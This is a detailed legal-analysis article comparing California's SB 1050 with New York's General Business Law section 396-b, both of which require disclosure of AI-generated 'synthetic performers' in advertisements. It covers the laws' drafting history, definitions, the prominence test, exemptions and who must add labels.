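# How California's SB 1050 differs from New York's law on synthetic performers in advertising

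## The two laws and where they came from

New York and California have each passed a law requiring advertisers to tell the public when a person in an advertisement is computer-generated and does not exist. New York's law, section 396-b of the state's General Business Law, has applied since 9 June 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 1050, on 16 September 2026, and it is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Both states allow advertisers to use such figures if they label them.

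Suppose a cosmetics company promotes a skin cream with a short online video in which a woman rubs the cream into her cheek and recommends it. The company's marketing staff generated her face and voice with an AI tool. Under the New York law, the company must conspicuously disclose that the video contains a "synthetic performer", the term both states use for a figure like her. The duty falls on a business that deals in a product or service and creates an advertisement for it. According to Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, the figure's presence is enough to trigger the duty, so the company would have to label the video even if everything it said about the cream were true. The duty applies only if the company has actual knowledge that the performer is synthetic, as Jablon and Malouf explain in *New York Started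 It. California Looks To Be Next* (2026), and the company could hardly deny knowing this when its own staff generated her.

In California the same video needs a label because the woman features "prominently", which the statute defines to include delivering the sales message. The final text, available on the legislative tracking service GovBuddy's page *SB 1050* (2026), makes it unlawful to create such an advertisement and have it published without a "clear and conspicuous disclosure". The statute gives two model labels, "this performance features a synthetic performer" and "no human performer is depicted", and the company's own wording must be close to one of them. If the company runs only the woman's voice on the radio, it must label the advertisement in California but not in New York.

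### Invented people and copied people

A synthetic performer is a computer-made figure that seems to be a human performer but is not recognizable as any real person. California's definition also covers voices. Neither law addresses digital replicas, which are computer-made likenesses or voices of real, identifiable people.

The usual example of a synthetic performer is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress who appeared in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), a staff analysis of the California bill, lists her social media following, talent agency, profile in *The New York Times* and several advertisements. Her creator called her the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman. SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents American screen actors, replied that she was not an actor but a character generated by a program trained on performers' work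 without permission or payment. The analysis's example of a digital replica is James Dean, whom film-makers cast in a new film in 2019, more than sixty years after his death.

The law treats digital replicas differently from synthetic performers because a replica depicts a real person who can consent, refuse or sue. California's Civil Code already makes a business liable for knowingly using a person's likeness in advertising without permission. In 2026 a separate bill, SB 1111, expressly added digital replicas to the state's right of publicity, the right to control commercial use of one's own identity (Frankfurt Kurnit, *California Legislation*, 2026). New York has similar protections. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law* explains that deepfakes of real people fall under the state's Civil Rights Law, not section 396-b. Governor Kathy Hochul also signed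 a companion bill on replicas of dead performers the same day she signed the advertising law. Katten's *Fashion and entertainment professionals take note* explains that the companion bill requires makers of films and recordings to get the heirs' consent.

A synthetic performer such as Tilly Norwood does not depict a real person whose consent could be required, so the two legislatures turned to disclosure instead. An advertiser could avoid the label and stay outside both laws by generating a "twin" of a real model. Manatt's *New York Synthetic Performer Law* warns that this would bring the advertiser under publicity statutes and union contracts, which have their own requirements for consent and pay.

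Computer-generated influencers were already earning money from advertising when the bills came up. Lil Miquela, who dates from 2016, was presented for years as a Brazilian American teenager from Downey, California, and appeared in campaigns for Calvin Klein and Prada. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), another staff analysis, quotes a *New York Times* report that put her earnings at about $73,920 a post and her following at 2.4 million. A team at a technology company writes her captions and story lines.

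### New York, June 2025 to June 2026

Senator Michael Gianaris introduced New York's bill on 9 June 2025, and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8420A* (2025) lists a predecessor from the 2023–2024 session. The legislature passed the bill on 17 June, eight days after its introduction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Legislature adopted law*. Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Enacts Laws Requiring Advertising Disclosures and NIL Consent* records that the vote was unanimous. Lawyers cite the measure as S.8420-A/A.8887-B because each chamber had its own copy, and the letters at the end mark amended versions.

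Hochul signed it almost six months later, on 11 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Law to Make Advertisers Disclose AI Actors* (2025) reported that New York would be the first state with such a rule and that it would take effect 180 days after she signed it, which is 9 June 2026.

New York's legislature amended section 396-b, a 1965 provision on dealers' advertisements, instead of writing a separate AI statute. That probably explains why the duty to disclose falls on people "engaged in the business of dealing" in goods or services and not on everyone involved in an advertisement.

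### California, February to September 2026

Senator Angelique Ashby, a Democrat from Sacramento, introduced SB 1050 on 12 February 2026, two months after Hochul signed New York's law. LegiScan's *CA SB1050* (2026) lists the bill's seven committee votes and three floor votes.

| Date in 2026 | Who voted | For–against |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Senate privacy committee | 7–0 |
| 21 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 13–0 |
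| 14 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 7–0 |
| 28 May | Full Senate | 38–0 |
| 16 June | Assembly privacy committee | 13–2 |
| 23 June | Assembly arts and entertainment committee | 9–0 |
| 30 June | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 10–1 |
| 13 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 12–1 |
| 31 August | Full Assembly | 66–7 |
| 31 August | Full Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 40–0 |

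The text changed a good deal between those votes, so older commentary may describe an earlier version. Ashby's February version covered figures produced with any "computational techniques". It applied to anyone who used such a figure while creating or disseminating an advertisement, and it required the label to be close to the performer. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that a broadcaster could have been liable for a customer's missing label. In April Ashby agreed to exempt broadcasters and platforms until someone serves them with a court order, and to leave out audio-only advertisements. In June she put audio advertisements back in and loosened the rules on the label.

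Legislators added the word "prominently", which limits SB 1050's labeling requirement, in August. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined in mid-June required a label whenever an advertisement included a synthetic performer, and the bill was amended after that only on 13 and 19 August. A lawyer's note from July therefore describes a bill without the limit that is now the main point in comparisons with New York's law.

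Newsom signed SB 1050 at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters in Los Angeles, and it became chapter 246 of the state's statutes for 2026. Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, according to GovBuddy, unless they name another date or carry an urgency clause, which brings a law into force at once. SB 1050 does neither, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027. That gives advertisers in California 107 days between the signing and the start date, compared with 180 in New York.

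### Who wanted the laws, and who fought them

SAG-AFTRA backed both laws. *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026), identifies the union as the New York law's biggest supporter. In California, the union officially sponsored the bill and, according to its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, helped to write its language. It argued publicly that people deserve to know who is selling to them. It also told legislators that disclosure would give advertisers and consumers "a clear choice" about replacing human performers, a concern more typical of a union. Limits on AI had been a major issue in the 2023 Hollywood strike, and the union's latest agreement with the studios requires producers to notify it and bargain before they use a synthetic performer. Labour federations and technology-policy groups, including Common Sense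 Media and TechEquity Action, also supported the California bill.

The politicians mixed the same two motives. In the press release *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (Governor of California, 2026), Newsom first said that Californians "deserve to know when the person selling them something isn’t a person at all". Ashby, in the same release, credited her bill with "disallowing AI to replace real people". This overstates the bill, because the statute expressly leaves advertisers free to create and distribute synthetic content. Any help for actors is indirect, since a brand that would find the label embarrassing may hire a person instead. In the bill's formal findings, the legislature cited only the consumer's interest, not workers'.

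Advertising trade groups opposed the New York bill while it was in the legislature. The American Association of Advertising Agencies (4As) argued that the bill would make compliance uncertain, burden brands that advertise in the state and hold back innovation. The New York State Broadcasters Association welcomed some of the exemptions that legislators added but, as Huamani reports, still thought the definition of a synthetic performer was too broad.

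The 4As was also involved in California, where it opposed SB 1050 outright along with the Association of National Advertisers and the American Advertising Federation. MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) quotes the industry as complaining of "severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech".

A second group took a softer position. By June the Motion Picture Association, the technology trade group TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and several broadcasting and internet associations had registered as "oppose unless amended". A coalition led by TechNet objected in a letter that the bill required labels even where a synthetic figure would not mislead anyone about the product, and that consumers who see labels everywhere learn to ignore them. The coalition also feared private lawsuits and penalties that add up each time an online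 advertisement is shown.

The coalition got some of what it asked for. The final text exempts AI that serves only as an accessibility feature, which the coalition had requested in almost the same words, and the August limit to prominent performers partly addresses its complaint about incidental figures. Ashby's bill became law without the coalition's larger requests, which were a test of whether the figure is likely to deceive a consumer about something that matters to the purchase, a grace period for correcting mistakes, and a $25,000 cap on penalties.

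### The lawyers' comparison

Law firms began comparing the two statutes before Newsom signed the second, SB 1050. Together, their comparisons show that California's law is stricter than New York's on the form of the disclosure but narrower in scope.

A Frankfurt Kurnit post updated on 14 October 2026, after the signing, supports the half about scope. The firm writes that California's law, unlike New York's, applies to the "prominent" use of synthetic performers. It adds that this includes voiceovers and that California enforces the rule through its existing false advertising law. The firm does not rank the two states on the form of the label.

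That other half comes from the model wording. Jablon and Malouf, of the firm Greenspoon Marder, quoted California's two formulas on 2 September, two weeks before the signing, and described New York as requiring a conspicuous disclosure. They did not conclude from this that California was stricter. But ArentFox Schiff, writing before the bill reached the Assembly floor, called California "less forgiving" because the bill did not require actual knowledge.

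## What counts as a synthetic performer, and in which advertisements

Whether California's law is narrower than New York's depends first on how each statute defines a synthetic performer. New York's definition closely follows the one in the Commercials Contract, SAG-AFTRA's agreement for actors in advertisements, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Enacts AI Advertising Disclosure Law Focused on 'Synthetic Performers'*. In April 2026 Ashby agreed to put nearly the same words into SB 1050, but later amendments made the two states' definitions less alike. The table compares the enacted wording, taken from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) and the final California text on GovBuddy.

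| Element | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| The thing itself | "digitally created asset" | "digital figure, voice, or representation" |
| How someone made it | "created, reproduced, or modified by computer, using generative artificial intelligence or a software algorithm" | "created in whole or in part using generative artificial intelligence" |
| Impression | "intended to create the impression" | "creates the realistic impression" |
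| Kind of performance | "audiovisual and/or visual" | "audio, audiovisual, or visual" |
| Resemblance to real people | "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer" | "not recognizable as any identifiable natural person" |

SB 1050's definitions went through four versions. The Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the February text, a Senate floor analysis covers the April text, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the June text. The remaining changes were made in August, according to LegiScan's list of amendments.

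| Version (2026) | Tools | Impression | Real people | Audio-only advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | AI, machine learning or "computational techniques" | Resembles a human | Not based on or derived from a real person | Covered |
| 23 April | The same | "creates the impression" | Not recognizable as a real performer | Excluded |
| 11 June | Generative AI | "creates the impression" | Not recognizable as a real performer | Covered |
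| August (final) | Generative AI | "creates the realistic impression" | Not recognizable as a real person | Covered |

Both states' definitions depend on the words "performer" and "performance", which neither statute defines. Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) suggests that New York's definition may cover digital extras as well as lead actors. In a letter of 8 June to the Assembly privacy committee, TechNet's coalition, which opposed California's bill, gave the example of a computer-made human hand modelling a product. It asked legislators to exempt figures that serve only as illustration, but they did not add that exemption. A hand is arguably a "representation" that gives a realistic impression of a hand model at work, so advertisers cannot safely assume that the definition excludes figures without faces.

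The day before New York's law took effect, Mon (2026) wrote in *NY “Synthetic Performer” Law Goes into Effect* that advertisers who had tried to prepare had run into questions without clear answers.

### A figure built with conventional graphics

Suppose a car manufacturer hires an effects studio to build a digital human driver by hand for its commercial. Artists sculpt his face on a computer, paint his skin, attach a skeleton and set its poses. Rendering software then calculates how light falls on him in each frame. No AI model trained on pictures of people generates any part of him.

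In California the driver is not a synthetic performer, because the definition covers only figures made at least partly with generative AI. In New York he probably is one, because the rendering program is a "software algorithm". Cooley reads the phrase that way without qualification. Reed Smith's *Fake Performer, Real Penalty* is more cautious and tells advertisers who use traditional computer graphics to consider whether the law covers them. Croke Fairchild notes that the point remains untested. Cooley's reading fits the text better, because the words "or a software algorithm" would add nothing if they meant only generative AI.

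The answer under New York's law is less clear if the studio uses motion capture to transfer a real actor's movements to the digital driver. Croke Fairchild points out that the actor may remain recognizable, which would take the driver outside the definition. That seems likely if the studio also copies the actor's face. If the face is invented, few viewers would recognize the actor from his movements alone, so the driver would probably count as a synthetic performer.

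California advertisers cannot avoid the definition just by calling their work conventional graphics. If the studio generates the driver's face with an AI tool and animates the rest by hand, it has used generative AI "in part", and the statute sets no minimum share. But the AI must be used to create the figure itself, so a hand-built driver in front of an AI-generated mountain road is outside the definition.

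The character Lil Miquela was created before image generators could produce a convincing person. In California, whether she counts as a synthetic performer may depend on which tools her team used for a particular advertisement, while in New York it doesn't matter whether they used an image generator or older graphics software.

The states also define generative AI slightly differently. Both describe technology that produces synthetic content by emulating the data that went into it, but New York adds that the models are "self-supervised", meaning they learn from raw data without people labelling the right answers. An advertiser would gain little in New York by showing that its tool had learned some other way, because the tool would still be a software algorithm, which New York's law also covers.

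SB 1050 could have ended up close to New York's law on this point, because Ashby's reference to "computational techniques" would have covered the hand-built driver. Opponents complained in April that the phrase did not distinguish generative AI from long-established production tools, and the June letter gave colour correction, motion stabilization and image sharpening as examples. Yet the coalition's own suggested redraft kept the phrase. Three days after the letter's date, Ashby went further than the coalition had suggested and cut the whole list down to generative AI.

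### Intended and accidental realism

New York's definition depends on whether someone intended the figure to pass for a human performance, while California's depends on whether it gives that impression. The difference rarely matters for a figure like Tilly Norwood, whose creator wants her to look real and largely succeeds, but it can matter when a figure comes across differently than its creator intended.

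A cereal commercial featuring a cartoon father with an enormous round head is probably outside both laws. Loeb & Loeb say New York's definition excludes cartoon characters, animals and fantastical figures when their makers do not intend them to represent a human. Jablon and Malouf read California's final wording as covering a realistic but nonexistent likeness, "not a stylized android". California's text is more favorable to the cereal company, because the cartoon father does represent a human and New York's definition contains no word like "realistic". Only in New York would the company have to argue that it meant viewers to see a drawing of a father and not a performance by one. That argument should succeed.

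Suppose a furniture shop asks an AI tool for a woman in the style of a storybook illustration to sit on a sofa in its online video, but viewers take the result for a real actress. In California she is a synthetic performer regardless of what the shop intended, while in New York the shop could argue that it never intended her to look human.

A shop that watches the finished video, sees how lifelike the generated woman is and publishes it anyway will struggle to deny that it intended her to seem real. New York's law also doesn't specify whose intention counts. It could be that of the shop, its advertising agency or the freelancer who typed the prompt.

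Conversely, a company may want a convincing synthetic spokesman but produce one with six fingers and a drifting gaze. Its intention satisfies that part of New York's definition, but in California the company could argue that he doesn't give a realistic impression of a human performance. This is probably the least important difference between the two tests, because few advertisers would want to run such a commercial.

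California's definition does not specify who must find the performer realistic. The legislature's findings refer to synthetic performers used in a way that "could reasonably be interpreted as a human performance", which suggests an ordinary viewer rather than an effects specialist.

In June, TechNet's industry coalition asked legislators to replace "human-like" with "highly-realistic", which it said would cover figures convincingly indistinguishable from natural people. The August amendments partly granted this request by removing "human-like" and adding "realistic", but without "highly". A figure that an attentive viewer could identify as computer-made might therefore still count, as long as the overall impression is realistic.

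### Lookalikes and altered models

New York's definition of a synthetic performer excludes a figure who is recognizable as a real "performer", whereas California's excludes one who is recognizable as a real "person". The difference would matter if an AI-generated toothpaste spokesman happened to look exactly like a Buffalo dentist who had never performed in anything, and the dentist's patients recognized him. The spokesman would not be a synthetic performer under California's definition, because he is recognizable as an identifiable person, but he would be one on a literal reading of New York's, because the dentist is not a performer.

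New York's legislators had no obvious reason to treat a dentist differently from an actor. A court could avoid that result by reading "natural performer" as any real person whom the figure appears to show performing. Reed Smith's summary of the New York law says "natural person", as if the two phrases meant the same thing. California removed this difficulty from its bill in August by changing "performer" to "person", but the change leaves a small gap. The dentist's face keeps the advertisement outside SB 1050, but he may have no claim under the Civil Code provision on likenesses, which requires knowing use.

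Neither statute specifies how many people must be able to recognize the figure. Almost anyone is recognizable to somebody, so if recognition by one person were enough, some advertisers would be exempt from the duty by accident.

The case is harder when AI alters a real performer. For example, a clothing retailer might film a model walking in a winter coat, then use generative AI to change her face, hair and skin so much that her family would not recognize her, while keeping her body and walk.

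California's definition fits this figure fairly well, because generative AI created her "in part" and she gives viewers a realistic impression of a human performer who is not recognizable as anyone. The retailer would have to choose its label carefully. The model wording "no human performer is depicted" would be doubtful, since a woman walked in front of the camera. The other model wording, that the performance features a synthetic performer, is less open to doubt.

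New York's text can be read either way. The word "modified" supports coverage, because an advertiser can modify only something that already exists. But the modified item must be a "digitally created asset", and the retailer could reply that a camera created the footage and a human gave the performance. Loeb & Loeb consider such alterations a grey area for regulators and courts to work out, but would generally not expect routine colour correction, cropping, noise reduction or basic retouching to turn a real performer into a synthetic one. The result should be the same in California where the retouched model remains recognizable.

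The February version of SB 1050 did not cover a real model altered past recognition, because it excluded any figure "based on, derived from, or intended to depict" an identifiable person. In April, Ashby replaced that exclusion with New York's test, which depends on whether the figure is recognizable as an identifiable person. The Senate Judiciary Committee described the April changes as narrowing the definition, but they widened it to include real people altered past recognition.

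### Voices on the radio and in video

The skin-cream company's radio advertisement needs no label in New York because the law exempts "audio advertisements". In California, the voice counts as a synthetic performer if it sounds like a real human and listeners cannot recognize it as any particular person's. California's law is therefore broader than New York's on audio, though narrower in other respects.

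In a floor alert before the Assembly vote, TechNet (2026) and allied industry groups objected that the bill now covered radio, podcast and streaming audio ads. They argued that a spoken disclosure would use up scarce airtime and that synthetic performers raise the least concern in audio. The point about airtime is fair, since an on-screen label adds no time to a video. The second claim is more doubtful, because radio listeners have no face or hands to check for mistakes, so a synthetic voice may be harder to detect on the radio than a synthetic actor is on television.

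New York's law is less clear about AI voice-overs in videos. For example, a hotel commercial might show only beaches and swimming pools while an AI-generated narrator describes them. The exemption for audio advertisements does not clearly apply, because the commercial is a video. The outcome then depends on whether the narrator gives an "audiovisual and/or visual performance".

The narrator probably does not count as a synthetic performer. In the definition, "audiovisual" describes the performance, not the advertisement, and a voice that belongs to no visible figure performs only in sound. It would also be strange if the same recording needed no label on the radio but needed one once the hotel added pictures of a beach. One could argue that the voice's performance is audiovisual because it is part of an audiovisual work. New York's broad phrase "digitally created asset" leaves room for that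 argument, but the definition never mentions voices.

New York's definition clearly covers a narrator who appears on screen as a computer-generated hotel guest, because the guest's performance is visible. In California, the hotel would need a label whether or not the narrator appears on screen.

New York's lawmakers narrowed the law's coverage of sound in stages. An earlier Assembly bill, A.606, covered any asset meant to give the impression of a natural performer, without requiring a visual or audiovisual performance. That wording could have included voices, since voice actors are performers. The enacted text added a visual or audiovisual requirement. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' notes, a last-minute amendment also excluded audio-only advertisements.

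In California, the April amendments to SB 1050 excluded audio-only advertisements but left the word "voice" in the definition of a synthetic performer. TechNet's coalition complained in its June letter that this left the status of AI voices in video unclear, and asked legislators to delete "voice". The amendments of 11 June instead removed the inconsistency by adding audio advertisements. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the same amendments aligned SB 1050 more closely with SB 1146, a separate bill on synthetic performers and digital replicas in health care advertising.

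### AI models in still pictures

A perfume company generates a picture of a woman holding its bottle and uses the picture on a billboard and in an online banner.

New York's law very likely covers both. The duty applies to advertisements "in any medium or media", and the definition includes performances that are only visual. The section protecting those who only carry advertisements names newspapers, magazines, billboards and transit advertisements, most of which would not need protection if a still picture could never break the rule. Croke Fairchild lists AI-generated models in product photography among the common cases that may need a label, and Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026) describes the law as reaching any "visual or audiovisual" advertisement. The perfume company could still argue that a woman in a photograph is not performing, but posing with a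 product is a model's job, and it would be odd if "performance" excluded it.

It is much less certain which advertisements California's law covers. Its definition of an advertisement begins with "any audio, video, or audiovisual message" and continues with "statement, audiovisual recording, digital communication, or other representation". The law's scope depends on which of these nouns "audio, video, or audiovisual" modifies.

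If the words "video or audiovisual" apply to the whole list, a still picture is not an advertisement under SB 1050. The drafting history gives some support for this reading. The February text began with "any message", which clearly covered printed pictures. In April Ashby agreed to insert "audiovisual" before "message", and the amended bill read "any video or audiovisual message". That change would have achieved little if a printed picture could still count as an "other representation". The definition of an advertising medium also ends with a catch-all for anyone who carries "an audio or audiovisual advertisement", which doesn't mention pictures.

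If the adjectives apply only to "message", the picture counts as a digital communication or another representation. The grammar also gives this reading some support, since "audiovisual recording" later in the list would otherwise repeat "audiovisual" needlessly. The April amendments also contained a separate sentence excluding audio-only advertisements, which legislators would not have needed if "audiovisual" already limited every item. The definition extends to representations disseminated "in any manner or by any means", which would be odd wording if it were meant to exclude print.

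The text does not settle the matter, but the banner seems more likely to need a label than the billboard. SB 1050 applies only when the advertiser has the advertisement published in an "advertising medium", a term that expressly includes online platforms and digital advertising networks. The definition does not name billboard companies, so the owner of a printed billboard would probably have to qualify under the catch-all for people who distribute audio or audiovisual advertisements. If the woman in the banner blinks or turns her head in a short loop, the banner is a video, and the company can no longer rely on the argument about still pictures.

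## Which appearances require a label and which are exempt

New York requires a label whenever a synthetic performer appears in an advertisement, regardless of how large the figure is, how long it stays on screen or what it does there. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the advertiser must disclose "that a synthetic performer is in such advertisement".

California requires a label only if the advertisement "prominently" includes a synthetic performer. In ordinary English that suggests size or screen time, but the statute on GovBuddy defines the word by the performer's role. A synthetic performer appears prominently if it is doing any one of these things:

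- "demonstrating or illustrating the product or service" in the foreground
- "providing or voicing" the narration or commercial message, on or off camera
- "illustrating or reacting to" that narration or message

Only the first role requires the figure to be in the foreground. A small background figure who nods at a slogan therefore counts as prominent. A figure who fills the screen may not count as prominent if they demonstrate nothing, say nothing and have no connection to the narration.

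### Four figures in one video

Suppose a noodle restaurant chain publishes an online video. A presenter in the foreground holds up a bowl and says that the cooks simmer the broth for twelve hours. A diner at the table behind her smiles at this claim. A blurred passer-by walks past the window, and at the end an unseen voice gives the price. The chain's own staff generated all four with AI. They seem real, but nobody could recognize any of them as a specific real person.

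A single figure can be enough to require a label, so the table takes each one separately, as if humans played the other three.

| AI-made figure | Label in New York? | Label in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Presenter | Yes | Yes |
| Voice-over | Probably not | Yes |
| Smiling diner | Yes | Yes |
| Blurred passer-by | Probably | No, unless he illustrates the script |

The presenter clearly requires a label in California on two separate grounds, because she shows the product in the foreground and delivers the sales message.

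A synthetic voice-over needs a label in California because it provides off-camera narration. It probably doesn't need one in New York, since a voice without a visible figure isn't a visual performance.

The diner, who sits silently behind the presenter, needs a label in New York because he is visible. California's definition covers him because he reacts to the commercial message. It would not cover him if it included only demonstrating and narrating, since he does not speak and need not touch his noodles.

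The passer-by is harder to classify under New York's law. Walking past a window is a typical job for a film extra, and the statute has no exception for minor parts. The chain could argue that he is part of the setting, because ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* advises that the law does not cover AI-generated backgrounds and scenery. That argument is convincing only if he is so blurred that viewers see a moving smudge and not a person.

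In California the passer-by needs no label as long as nothing in the script relates to him. If the presenter says that the restaurant is on the busiest street in town while he walks past, he arguably illustrates her narration. The chain would then have to label him, even though his appearance hasn't changed.

### How far "reacting" and "illustrating" reach

California's third role covers many of the figures that the word "prominently" seems to exempt, because advertisers seldom pay for a figure unrelated to the message. Background figures in a commercial are usually there to enjoy the product, admire it or look like the sort of people who buy it, and a narrator is often describing that.

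At an Assembly hearing on 23 June, a witness for the Motion Picture Association asked whether a stadium full of synthetic people would count as prominent because it took up much of the screen. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur raised a similar case, with the real Jennifer Lopez performing in front of a generated crowd (CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Arts, Entertainment, Sports, and Tourism*, 2026).

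Under the enacted definition, the size of the crowd doesn't matter. If Lopez sings and the crowd cheers the song, the advertiser can argue that no label is needed because the spectators are reacting to a concert. That argument fails if she holds up a soft drink and recommends it and the crowd roars, because the spectators are then reacting to the commercial message. It also fails if a narrator says that the drink brings people together while the camera moves across the stands, because the crowd then illustrates the narration.

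Industry groups criticized this part of the definition before the final vote. TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2026) called it overbroad and contrary to the ordinary meaning of "prominently". The second objection is fair, because few people would call a smiling diner in the background prominent. The groups' claim that the definition gave advertisers no meaningful clarity is less persuasive. An advertiser can usually tell a figure's purpose from its own script, whereas a test based on screen size would need a threshold.

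Reactions can also mislead viewers, which is a reason to cover them. The diner's smile suggests that customers like the noodles, but if the diner is synthetic, the smile isn't a real customer's reaction. It may also persuade viewers more than the presenter's claim about the broth, since they expect a presenter to praise the food.

An advertiser who relies on a summary could easily miss that a performer who illustrates or reacts to the product also counts as prominent. Jablon and Malouf explain "prominently" only as appearing in the foreground with the product or providing the narration or message. A restaurant chain that followed their note would label a synthetic presenter or voice-over, but not a video in which only the diner was synthetic. GovBuddy's summary, printed above the statute, omits the prominence condition, which makes the labeling requirement look broader than it is.

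### How the condition entered the bill

The early versions of SB 1050 had no prominence condition. Neither the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the February text nor the California Senate's *False advertising* (2026), a floor analysis of the April text, contains one. The redraft that TechNet's coalition sent to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 8 June still began with an advertisement that "includes a synthetic performer".

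The word "prominently" probably entered the bill on 11 June. At the hearing on 23 June, the Motion Picture Association's witness said a "new amendment" limited the duty to performers who appear prominently, and Zbur asked for the idea to be better defined. Both were presumably discussing the 11 June text, since LegiScan lists no other amendments until 13 August. ArentFox Schiff also reported the limit while the bill was on its way to the Assembly floor. However, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection left the word out of its summary of the 11 June version, which would suggest that legislators added it in August.

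One witness contradicts this account, though the other evidence is stronger. Robert Boykin, representing TechNet at the same hearing, complained about the "recent removal" of the word, according to CalMatters. He may have misspoken, or the transcript may be wrong, since it garbles several speakers' names.

Legislators seem to have added the definition of "prominently" separately, on 13 or 19 August. The stadium questions suggest that the June text did not define it, and TechNet's alert quoted parts of the definition before the Assembly voted on 31 August.

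The condition exempts some of the incidental figures that opponents had complained about, such as the blurry AI-generated people who provide "lifestyle context" in the June letter's example. Shane Gusman, who represented SAG-AFTRA at the hearing, said the union had accepted significant amendments to ease such concerns but would not let them undermine the bill. The later definition also addresses the request for clarity from Zbur, who wanted the law to survive a constitutional challenge.

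Under the definition, a figure that only illustrates the product or the message can still require a label. The synthetic hand in the coalition's letter, for example, would need one if it appeared in the foreground and the law treated it as a performer.

### Trailers and other advertisements for expressive works

Both states exempt advertisements for films, television programs, video games and other expressive works if the advertisement's use of a synthetic performer is "consistent with its use in the expressive work". The wording is nearly the same in both states, though Jablon and Malouf mention only New York's exemption.

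If a film features an AI-generated actress, a trailer made from her scenes needs no label in either state. Neither law requires a label on the film itself, and the trailer uses her just as the film does.

The studio then adds to the trailer a generated moviegoer who walks out of a theater and calls the film the best of the year. He doesn't appear in the film, so his use in the trailer can't be consistent with it. The studio must label the trailer in New York because he appears in it, and in California because he delivers part of the sales message.

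Neither statute defines when a synthetic performer's use in a trailer is "consistent" with its use in the film, so it is unclear whether some trailers are exempt. For example, a studio might generate a new shot for the trailer in which the film's synthetic doctor, still in character, invites viewers to come aboard. She never does this in the film, but the exemption should probably apply because she is the same performer in the same role. The studio would have a weaker claim to the exemption if she appeared in the film for only four seconds and the trailer presented her as its star.

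If a studio generates a villager only for the trailer of a film with an entirely human cast, the exemption doesn't apply because the film has no synthetic performance for the trailer to be consistent with. The studio must label the trailer in New York. In California, the requirement also depends on whether the villager appears prominently. A publisher has a similar problem if it promotes a novel with a video of generated actors, because the novel is an expressive work but contains no synthetic performers.

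The exemption also depends on what the advertisement promotes. If a burger chain pays the studio to show the ship's doctor eating its burger, the commercial promotes burgers as well as the film, so the chain can't safely rely on the exemption.

California's list of works ends with "similar audio or audiovisual works", while New York's ends with similar "audiovisual" works. A video advertisement for a podcast with a synthetic host therefore fits California's wording more easily. But New York introduces its list with "including but not limited to", so a podcast probably qualifies there too.

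### Translation and accessibility

Both states also exempt advertisements that use AI solely for the "language translation of a human performer". If a real chef recommends the noodles in English and the restaurant chain uses AI to dub her into Spanish, the chain needs no label. The exemption matters more in California, where an unrecognizable Spanish voice would otherwise be a synthetic performer delivering the commercial message. The exemption wouldn't protect the chain if it also used AI to add claims the chef didn't make, because adding claims isn't translation.

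California's exemption applies to advertisements that use generative AI solely for translation or accessibility, and the word "solely" could cause trouble. Suppose the chain dubs the chef into Spanish and also uses AI to generate the street outside the window. The street needs no label because it is not a performer. But on a literal reading, the advertisement would lose the exemption because of the street, and the chain would have to label the Spanish voice. A court could avoid this odd result by considering only the AI used on performers. The problem matters less in New York, where the voice alone probably isn't a synthetic performer and the chef on screen is still a recognizable human.

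California's exemption also covers "other accessibility features", which the statute doesn't define. The phrase comes from the coalition's June letter, which gave audio descriptions, sign-language overlays and improved captions as examples. Boykin was still asking for the change on 23 June, so legislators must have added it in August.

Captions hardly need the exemption, because text on a screen is not a performer. The exemption matters more for audio description, in which a voice describes the picture for blind viewers. In California, an AI-generated voice doing this would be providing off-camera narration, which the exemption frees from the label requirement. In New York, such a voice probably needs no label anyway.

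The states are more likely to differ over a generated sign-language interpreter. California exempts the interpreter if the advertiser uses generative AI for nothing else. New York has no general exemption for accessibility, and the interpreter is a visible synthetic figure. The advertiser could still argue that it is translating a human performer, since American Sign Language is a separate language from English. That argument works if the interpreter signs a real presenter's speech, but it is much weaker if the interpreter signs a written slogan or a synthetic presenter's words.

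According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, the June version of SB 1050 also exempted advertisers that used synthetic performers as health care providers to sell health products, but only if SB 1146, a separate bill on health care advertising, also became law. The enacted text of SB 1050 has no such exception, so an AI-generated doctor who recommends vitamins needs a label in California.

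## Who must disclose, and what they must know

Suppose a mattress company hires an advertising agency to make a short video. The agency generates an actor who lies down on the mattress and describes its springs. The company approves the video, which then runs on an online platform and a local television station. Both states require a label because the actor is visible and demonstrates the product, but their laws differ on who has to add it.

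### The brand and its agency in New York

New York's duty falls on a business that deals in some property or service and "produces or creates" an advertisement for "any such property or service". The word "such" means that the advertisement must promote something the business itself deals in. The mattress company meets this description because the video promotes its mattresses. The agency deals in advertising services, which the video doesn't promote. On this literal reading, which Croke Fairchild prefers, a pure agency would have to label only advertisements for its own services.

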